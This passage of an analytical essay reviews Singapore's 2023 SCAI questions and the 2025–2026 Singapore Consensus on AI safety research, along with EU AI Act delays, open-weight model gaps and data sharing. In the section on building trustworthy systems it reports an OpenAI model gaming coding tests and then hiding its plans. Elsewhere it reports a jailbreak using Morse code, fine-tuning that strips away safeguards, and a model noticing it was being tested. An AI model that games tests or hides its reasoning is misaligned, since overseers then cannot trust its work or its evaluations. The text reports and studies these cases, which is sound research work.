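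Another law firm, Cobalt, gives a practical reason in *Digital Omnibus on AI*: the technical standards, the system for checking that products comply, and the Commission's guidelines were all unfinished. The delegates had warned that regulation would lag behind technology, but here the law was ahead of its standards, and companies would have faced duties without an agreed way to show that they had met them.

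The amendment made some progress in getting rules to fit together. Where medical-device law already contains similar requirements for AI, the EU can now limit the AI Act's application, which should spare the X-ray company some duplicate work. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has mostly gained time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. If that is right, finishing the standards by 2027 will make the law easier to follow but won't improve it. By the delegates' measures, Europe has done well at taking a position but poorly so far on standards.

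### Access, control and competition (Question 7)

The delegates' argument about the AI industry, in the text SCAI published for Question 7, runs roughly as follows:

1. Building AI currently takes a lot of computing power, advanced models and extensive training data.
2. Some organisations have far more of these than others.
3. Those organisations therefore gain power over the price and quality of AI, who can use it and what it produces.
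4. Their goals may not match society's. They may take risks too lightly, for example, or prefer profit to public benefit.
5. Their power can therefore harm people who have no say in how they use it.

The third step also assumes high barriers to entry, because having the most chips gives a company little lasting power if newcomers can easily rent chips or download a good model. The fourth step is true of small companies as well. Ten small developers in fierce competition might neglect safety more than one large developer would. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated both concentrated power and competitive races as serious risks, and a policy that reduces one could make the other worse.

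The delegates proposed that governments widen access to the resources needed to build AI, so that more organisations of different sizes could enter the market. Where power stayed concentrated, governments could limit the harm through regulation and norms such as openness about how companies build models. The delegates pointed out that governments had done this before with public utilities and telecommunications. For both approaches, the delegates suggested intervening at chokepoints, such as chip factories, chips optimised for particular laboratories, and the shortage of data in less widely used languages.

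#### Wider access and dangerous abilities

Wider access could also give more people dangerous abilities. If a model can help someone break into a power station's computers, a hundred organisations with that model are harder to watch than three.

The delegates acknowledged a trade-off between more and less control, and said that some things should stay closed. But their examples were personal information and healthcare data, which are dangerous to share because of privacy. They didn't say whether a model with dangerous abilities should stay closed. They came closer to an answer in one of their indicators, where they wanted regulation to distinguish between applications by their implications, as it does between nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

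Governments can separate the two uses of nuclear technology partly because both need scarce material that inspectors can track. The uses of AI are harder to separate because anyone who has a model's files can copy them, and the same model can repair a security flaw or exploit it.

The delegates treated different kinds of access together, but separating them would help. If something goes wrong, a government can withdraw a university's time on a public supercomputer, whereas a developer can't take back a published *open-weight* model, one whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run.

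The Chinese company Moonshot tried a compromise in October 2026 with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws) and reduced it before releasing the weights. Maier also points out that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights came out. Once they are out, other people can train the model further and might restore what Moonshot removed. So the delegates' first remedy still doesn't resolve the worry about misuse, and reducing that risk depends more on their second remedy, regulation, than they suggested.

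#### How far behind open-weight models are

The first of the delegates' four indicators is a mix of independent AI providers, large and small. The position of open-weight models is a partial test of whether such a mix exists, since a small company can build on one of these models without paying to train its own.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and proprietary models in days. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A Mozilla study, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, found a similar gap for Chinese models.

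The gap is small but hasn't clearly narrowed. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026, with several larger gaps in between. Laboratories may have stronger private models, which this method can't measure.

Kimi is also cheap to use. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found that Moonshot charged half as much as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5. This gives customers a real alternative to the leading proprietary models, but it is not the market the delegates wanted, because the organisations training the best open-weight models include a company as large as Amazon. Access to computing power has also widened much less than access to models. Kimi's predecessor had 2.8 trillion parameters, and few small companies own the hardware to run a model that large.

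### Collecting and sharing data (Question 2)

The delegates wrote in the text SCAI published for Question 2 that "high-quality data leads to high-quality AI." This is too simple, since developers can build a bad system from good data, but it is hard to dispute that bad data leads to bad AI. For example, a program that reads X-rays won't work well in Singapore if it has learned only from German patients with different diseases and scanners.

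Often the data exists but its holders won't share it. Hospitals worry about privacy, which the delegates said held up research even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Companies guard what their users write because it gives them an advantage over competitors. The delegates' examples of well-shared data were Wikipedia and Europeana, a platform where European museums and libraries publish digitised collections in standard formats.

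A good system for sharing would have to deal with several problems:

- *Quality.* The delegates adopted the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (usable with other data and software) and reusable. A dataset can satisfy all four and still be wrong, so they added qualities such as diversity and representativeness. They also wanted ways to make a trained model "unlearn" data that it should not have used.
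- *Valuation.* Knowing what data is worth would help people decide what to collect and keep. The delegates offered no method, and the value depends on the buyer. A thousand X-rays from a neglected population may be worth more to the company than a million from patients like those it already has.
- *Scale.* Large models need huge amounts of text, images, video or sound. The delegates suggested linking collections held in different places and exploring synthetic data, which a computer generates.
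- *Privacy.* Anonymisation and encryption protect people but can make data less useful. If a hospital removes patients' ages, researchers can't check whether the program fails more often with older people.
- *Rights.* Someone has to settle who owns the data and whether copyright allows its use. Countries also claim authority over data within their borders, which complicates sharing between them.
- *Reproducibility.* Other researchers should be able to repeat the work, for which they need the code, a description of the methods and access to the raw data.

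Reproducibility and privacy conflict because reproducing a study requires the raw data that a hospital wants to protect. The delegates' most concrete proposal, *Trusted Research Environments*, could ease this conflict. In a typical arrangement, the hospital keeps its records on secure computers. Approved researchers run their programs on those computers, and staff check the results before releasing them. A second team can then repeat the analysis without anyone sending out copies of the records.

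These environments have limits. Staff can easily check a table of average survival rates, but a trained model may have memorised details of individual patients, which they can't find just by reading its parameters. The approach also suits a hospital's known set of records better than the vast collections of web text used for language models.

Governments could also require publicly funded researchers to publish their datasets in a standard format. That would work for weather records but would conflict with Question 7's advice to keep healthcare data closed, unless medical researchers could meet the requirement through a secure environment.

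The delegates admitted that progress here is hard to measure. They suggested measuring data quality, unlearning and the "friction" of data flow, but left others to define the measures. One simple measure of friction would be the number of days between a researcher's request for data and permission to use it.

### Science, brain-inspired AI and education (Questions 4, 5 and 8)

For Question 4, the delegates assumed that problems such as climate change and disease are ultimately solvable and that AI could speed up the work. The main gaps they saw were that large models were poorly connected to methods for generating and testing hypotheses, and reasoned poorly about cause and effect. The chief indicator in SCAI's published text is AI that can solve theorems useful in many sciences, followed by AI-written papers of high impact on subjects like carbon storage, ageing and new materials. These two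 achievements could be far apart in time, because a computer can check a proof, but a theory of ageing needs experiments that may take years even if an AI proposes the theory quickly.

Question 5 is the most technical. The delegates wrote that brains learn from less experience than AI and use far less energy, partly because brains store and process information in the same place, while computers move it back and forth. Babies may also be born with basic concepts of places and objects. The delegates hoped to copy such features in software and chips, and to measure progress against human performance. A better test would compare the brain-inspired systems with ordinary AI given the same data and energy, since a good score alone wouldn't show that imitating the brain had helped. The delegates also asked whether the brain's structure favours human values. It is odd to hope so, given the warning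 in Question 6 that humans can hold abhorrent values.

The delegates were unusually confident about education. In the text SCAI published for Question 8, they assumed that few unsolved scientific problems stood in the way and that students would mainly need connectivity, a phone and a TV. But their list of obstacles begins with AI's factual errors, which are a serious problem in a tutor whose students can't yet spot them. They imagined AI tutors available at any hour, less marking for teachers, and courses improved with data from a hundred times more students. Most of their "indicators of progress" are uses like these, which a school could adopt without showing that students had learned more.

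### Misinformation and social good (Questions 10 and 11)

The delegates thought AI would make false information cheaper to produce and harder to detect, especially in languages other than English. Their proposals in SCAI's text for Question 10 include digital identities to trace sources, outside services to flag falsehoods, and a law requiring online channels to label AI-generated video until cameras that digitally sign their images become common. A signature can show that a photograph came from a camera, but not that its caption is true. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has required AI systems that were on the market before August to mark their output in machine-readable form, according to Cooley's table of deadlines. That rule applies to the makers of AI systems, whereas the delegates wanted one for the channels that spread the content. Labels may not achieve much in either case. Carnegie Endowment's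 *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024) concludes that the value of most measures against disinformation is quite uncertain, and that a label's effect can depend on its exact wording.

For Question 11, the delegates set out a procedure for governments and charities. An organisation would first learn from the developer what a model can do and what data it was trained on. It would then run a pilot alongside an independent evaluation, such as a randomised trial, and expand the programme only if the results justified it. The AI industry would help pay. J-PAL, whose director was a delegate, has since described an earlier step in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, in which developers compare a model's answers with reference answers, adjust the model and test it again. Poor communication and collaboration between researchers and their partner organisations can also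 be obstacles, according to the interviews in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025). The delegates expected that, over time, organisations would judge fewer pilots unsuccessful. This target is risky because organisations could meet it most easily by evaluating pilots less strictly.

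## From the questions to the 2025 Singapore Consensus

Singapore held the second SCAI on 26 April 2025, nearly seventeen months after the first. The one-day conference was subtitled "International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety". The 2023 conference had covered almost everything about AI, but this time the organisers wanted experts to identify the technical research that AI safety most needed, and the result was the Singapore Consensus.

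### Between the two meetings

Much of the groundwork for the Consensus came from outside Singapore. In January 2025 a large group of scientists, chaired by the Canadian machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, published the *International AI Safety Report*, which was backed by 33 governments. The report surveyed the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, a starting point the 2023 delegates did not have.

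A month later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a joint declaration in favour of open, safe and trustworthy AI, as Davies (2025) recounts in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*. Experts had criticised the declaration as too weak, and the two countries gave a similar reason for refusing. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the Singapore meeting, told Davies that Paris had left a "misimpression" that people disagreed about AI safety. Singapore held its meeting before the next summit, which was planned for India in 2026.

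### Who took part and how they wrote the text

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's regulator for telecommunications and media, organised the conference with support from MDDI. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, compared with 42 delegates from 16 countries in 2023. Many participants worked on AI safety full time, at research groups such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research or at the government safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also sent people.

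Eight researchers formed the planning committee: Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Canadian institute Mila, Tegmark of MIT, and Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes how the committee prepared a consultation draft from the *International AI Safety Report* and thirteen other research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. All participants received the draft and commented in writing and in person. After several rounds of changes, the final version came out on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting.

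In 2023 the delegates had begun with 170 proposals of their own. Starting from a draft was faster and tied the text closely to published research, but it gave the committee more influence, because it is easier to correct a paragraph than to notice a missing subject. The priorities also include some of the committee members' own work. Bengio's "Scientist AI" is a proposed system with no goals of its own that would estimate whether another AI's planned action is dangerous, and Tegmark's group studies how weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. Any survey of the field would probably mention both, but a different committee might have given them less space.

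### What the Consensus covers

The contributors use "safe" to mean trustworthy, reliable and secure. They cover only technical research that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful", and leave out research on policy. They focus mainly on general-purpose AI, such as language models and the agents built on them.

This definition is narrower than the one in Question 12, which also required a system to avoid unacceptable outcomes for society. A surveillance system could be trustworthy, reliable and secure for the government that runs it and still harm the people it watches. The contributors do include some social effects, such as those on jobs and mental health, but as things for researchers to measure.

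The Consensus follows the structure of the *International AI Safety Report*, and each of its three research areas refers to a matching part of the report. The report describes what scientists know about the risks, and the Consensus lists what they should work on next. Together the areas form a *defence in depth*, with several layers of protection to make it less likely that one failure leads to disaster.

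#### Assessing risk

Research in this area would help people judge how severe and how likely a harm is. One priority is the *uplift study*, which measures how much an AI system helps people with a dangerous task. Researchers give one group the system, withhold it from a similar group, and compare the results. If 10% of novices could plan a working cyberattack without the system and 25% could with it, the uplift would be 15 percentage points (the figures are invented). An ordinary test of the model's knowledge can't measure uplift, because the novices might have found the same answers with a search engine.

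Another priority is a secure way for outsiders to test a company's model. The contributors would like such tests to be double-blind, so that the evaluator cannot copy the model's parameters and the developer does not know exactly which tests the evaluator ran. The second condition addresses a worry from Question 1, that developers tune their systems to any test they can see. Song and colleagues think such infrastructure is possible, but say researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test requires.

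Current testing has limits. For example, one AI system consistently gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release.

#### Building trustworthy systems

The terms in the second area come from safety engineering. *Verification* checks that a system meets its specification, while *validation* checks that the specification was the right one. The self-driving car in Question 1, which met its standards but not its passengers' expectations, passes verification but arguably fails validation.

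One priority is to find loopholes in a specification before an AI system does. OpenAI trained a model to write programs that passed a set of tests. The model proposed in its written reasoning to "hack", then found ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. When OpenAI trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them. The contributors therefore want researchers to attack the specification, as they already attack finished systems.

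Another goal is to make safeguards for open-weight models that survive tampering. A few dozen steps of further training on harmful data are often enough to undo existing safeguards. The contributors suggest changing how developers pretrain these models, or teaching the models false but harmless information about dangerous topics.

#### Monitoring and intervening after deployment

The third area, control, starts from the assumption that some systems will misbehave despite careful design. It covers ways to monitor systems in use and to stop or override them, including very capable ones that may resist. It also extends beyond individual systems to tracing AI-generated content, identifying agents online, and helping society recover from accidents and misuse.

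### Areas of mutual interest

Although companies and countries compete over AI, the Singapore Consensus argues that they have *areas of mutual interest*, meaning research and information that developers would share widely out of self-interest. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety.

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to detect when a model is hiding an ability. Publishing the method saves its rivals $1 million, which costs the laboratory the same amount in lost advantage. But publishing also cuts the laboratory's expected losses from a rival's accident and the resulting public backlash by $3 million. With these invented figures, the laboratory gains $2 million by publishing, even if its rivals share nothing in return.

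The contributors include thresholds for unacceptable risk, methods of verification and warnings about newly discovered dangers among their examples. They make an exception for techniques that draw more dangerous abilities out of a model, since these could help an attacker or a competitor.

Incident reports, another of their examples, fit the argument less well. A company that reports a serious failure suffers embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while other companies get most of the benefit. Each company may prefer to read others' reports without writing its own, even though all would be better off if everyone reported. Aviation partly avoids this problem because the law requires much of the reporting.

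### How the two documents compare

| | SCAI Questions (2023) | Singapore Consensus (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development, governance and use of AI | Technical safety research, mainly on general-purpose AI |
| Form | Twelve questions with indicators of progress | Three research areas with open problems |
| Reliability (Question 1) | Specify open-ended tasks and test systems on them | Specification, robustness and formal verification |
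| Values (Question 6) | Choose values politically, then build them in | Methods for handling conflicting preferences and following the law |
| Catastrophe (Question 9) | Agree on warning signs despite disagreement | Risk thresholds, forecasting and study of loss of control |
| Evaluation (Question 12) | Measure harm before and after deployment | Field tests, better measurement and shared incident reports |

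Question 6 changed the most. The 2023 delegates had rejected "user intent" as a target for alignment. The Singapore Consensus notes that scientists can't yet tell what goals or values a model has, if any, and that in practice alignment research tries to make AI behave "as intended". This is close to the target the delegates rejected, and somebody still has to decide whose intentions count. The Consensus does discuss disagreement among people and suggests drawing on voting and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. But mathematics can't determine who gets a vote, and the Consensus leaves out the delegates' three layers of global, national and private decisions.

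On Question 9, the Singapore Consensus acknowledges that experts disagree about loss of control, which some consider implausible within several years and others consider likely. It recommends collecting better evidence, including through the Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used later that year. It leaves out the question of who decides whether a risk is worth taking, and most of Question 12's division of duties between developers and deployers.

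Of the other eight subjects, the Singapore Consensus leaves out governance (Question 3) because it explicitly excludes policy research. On access and competition (Question 7), it only mentions market concentration as something to measure, and on data (Question 2), it mostly covers the problem of filtering what models learn from. It still addresses misinformation (Question 10), through research on watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content. Scientific discovery, brain-inspired AI, better teaching and social programmes are no longer aims. The narrower scope probably made agreement easier, because a Chinese and an American scientist can endorse the same research on watermarks without agreeing on who should regulate speech.

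### How much the Consensus owes to the questions

The Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025* says the 2025 discussions built on both the SCAI Questions and the *International AI Safety Report*. The two meetings belonged to the same series and had the same host government, and several people returned. Bryan Low, a sherpa in 2023, came back as a participant. Zhang Hongjiang and Rumman Chowdhury, who had been delegates in 2023, also returned, as did He Ruimin, who had been one of the first conference's directors.

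Yet the Consensus does not cite the SCAI Questions in its text or its 148 references. Any influence on the wording can only be inferred from similar content, which is weak evidence because the other research agendas cover many of the same subjects. Ideas peculiar to 2023 would be better evidence, but the Consensus does not include such ideas as the three layers of values or measuring a population before a product's release. The questions may have informed the conversation, but the Consensus reads much more like a sequel to the *International AI Safety Report*.

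### What the participants agreed to

Bengio and 87 co-authors wrote *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). No state or company signed it as a party, though the word "consensus" could suggest an agreement between governments. Nobody has to fund the research, carry it out or share the results. Davies describes those present as including leaders from 11 countries, among them the United States and China, but the official description mentions only participants from 11 countries. It also states that the contributors gave their own views, which did not necessarily reflect those of their employers.

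The agreement is also modest in substance, since the contributors broadly agreed that these areas are worth researching. That is much easier than agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because someone who considers loss of control very unlikely can still support a study of how likely it is.

The Singapore Consensus does not rank the research by importance, despite the word "priorities" in its full title. It covers thirteen topics, many of which contain several research programmes, and a funder with money for only one could not tell from the text which to choose. The advantage of such a broad list is that researchers from rival countries and companies can all support it.

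### Reception and criticism

Much of the early comment came from people involved in the project. Xue called the document a promising sign in a time of geopolitical fragmentation. Tegmark pointed out that companies could discuss their safety concerns without giving away their "secret sauce". IMDA officials wrote in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that the Consensus could give countries a common language and help them develop local systems in line with international best practice. The claim about local systems goes too far, because the document mostly lists unsolved research problems. A developer in Jakarta could use it to choose a research project but not to check that a product is safe.

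The most direct criticism came in the next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It acknowledges that not all contributors agree on how to rank the research, that people from only some parts of the world wrote the text, in English, and that billions of people who don't use generative AI have no part in the conversation.

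They also criticize the decision to leave out policy. They write that researchers had predicted some prominent AI incidents of the past year and had known for years how to prevent them, but that market incentives were too weak to make companies act. More research would not have helped much in those cases. The 2025 contributors had partly answered this by saying from the start that technical solutions were necessary but not sufficient. Still, the 2026 criticism supports the broader approach of 2023, when the delegates' questions covered both safety methods and the rules for using them.

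### The 2026 update

Singapore held a second International Scientific Exchange from 17 to 19 May 2026, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*. It drew more than 100 participants from 13 countries (12 by the government's count). The Future of Life Institute, the industry body Frontier Model Forum and Beijing-based Concordia AI supported it. Contributors included Low, Chowdhury and Jaan Tallinn, who was a delegate in 2023.

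Whether the 2026 meeting counts as a third SCAI is mostly a matter of naming. SCAI's official website lists the 2025 meeting as the second edition and lists no third. The 2026 organisers kept the subtitle and dropped the SCAI name, but they met specifically to update SCAI's document.

The new edition, dated July 2026, adds societal resilience as a fourth research area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task.

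Testing had also become harder. Apollo Research found that a Claude 4.6 model's output often included remarks that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that its own tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The double-blind arrangement proposed in 2025 would not solve this, because it hides the test from the developer, not the model. Bengio and colleagues want tests with fewer clues that a model could recognise, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to oversee other AI systems.

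The 2026 contributors define areas of mutual interest more cautiously, as work on which developers can collaborate with little downside. This definition is easier to defend than the claim that sharing is in developers' self-interest, but it gives them less reason to share, because collaboration with little downside may still not be worth the effort.

### Use by funders and governments

Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, welcomed offers of funding for research projects that the Consensus had prioritised, but did not name the funders or give amounts. She also said that the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the discussions with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Singapore AI Safety Institute makes the Consensus available among its resources and invites further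 views on it (*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025).

The Government of Singapore updated its National AI Strategy on 20 May 2026, two days after Teo's speech. In the update, it says others have cited the Consensus internationally as a practical contribution, but it gives no examples. The government has committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research and training from 2025 to 2030, and plans to invest in safety research, partly through new research centres. It does not attribute this spending to the Consensus, and the money also covers subjects such as resource-efficient AI and robotics. The government is also assessing whether Singapore needs a general AI law.

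Singapore has since raised ideas that would commit governments to more than a research agenda. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly in September that countries should explore such a convention. The convention could be a treaty that sets out basic principles and creates institutions for cooperation. He also suggested that an international body might be needed to set technical standards for AI.

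At a virtual meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he compared it to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. The proposal and the comparison match the Consensus, but AsiaOne mentions no connection, so the link is an inference. Wong suggested that interested countries first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then test ways of exchanging it securely before considering a wider system.
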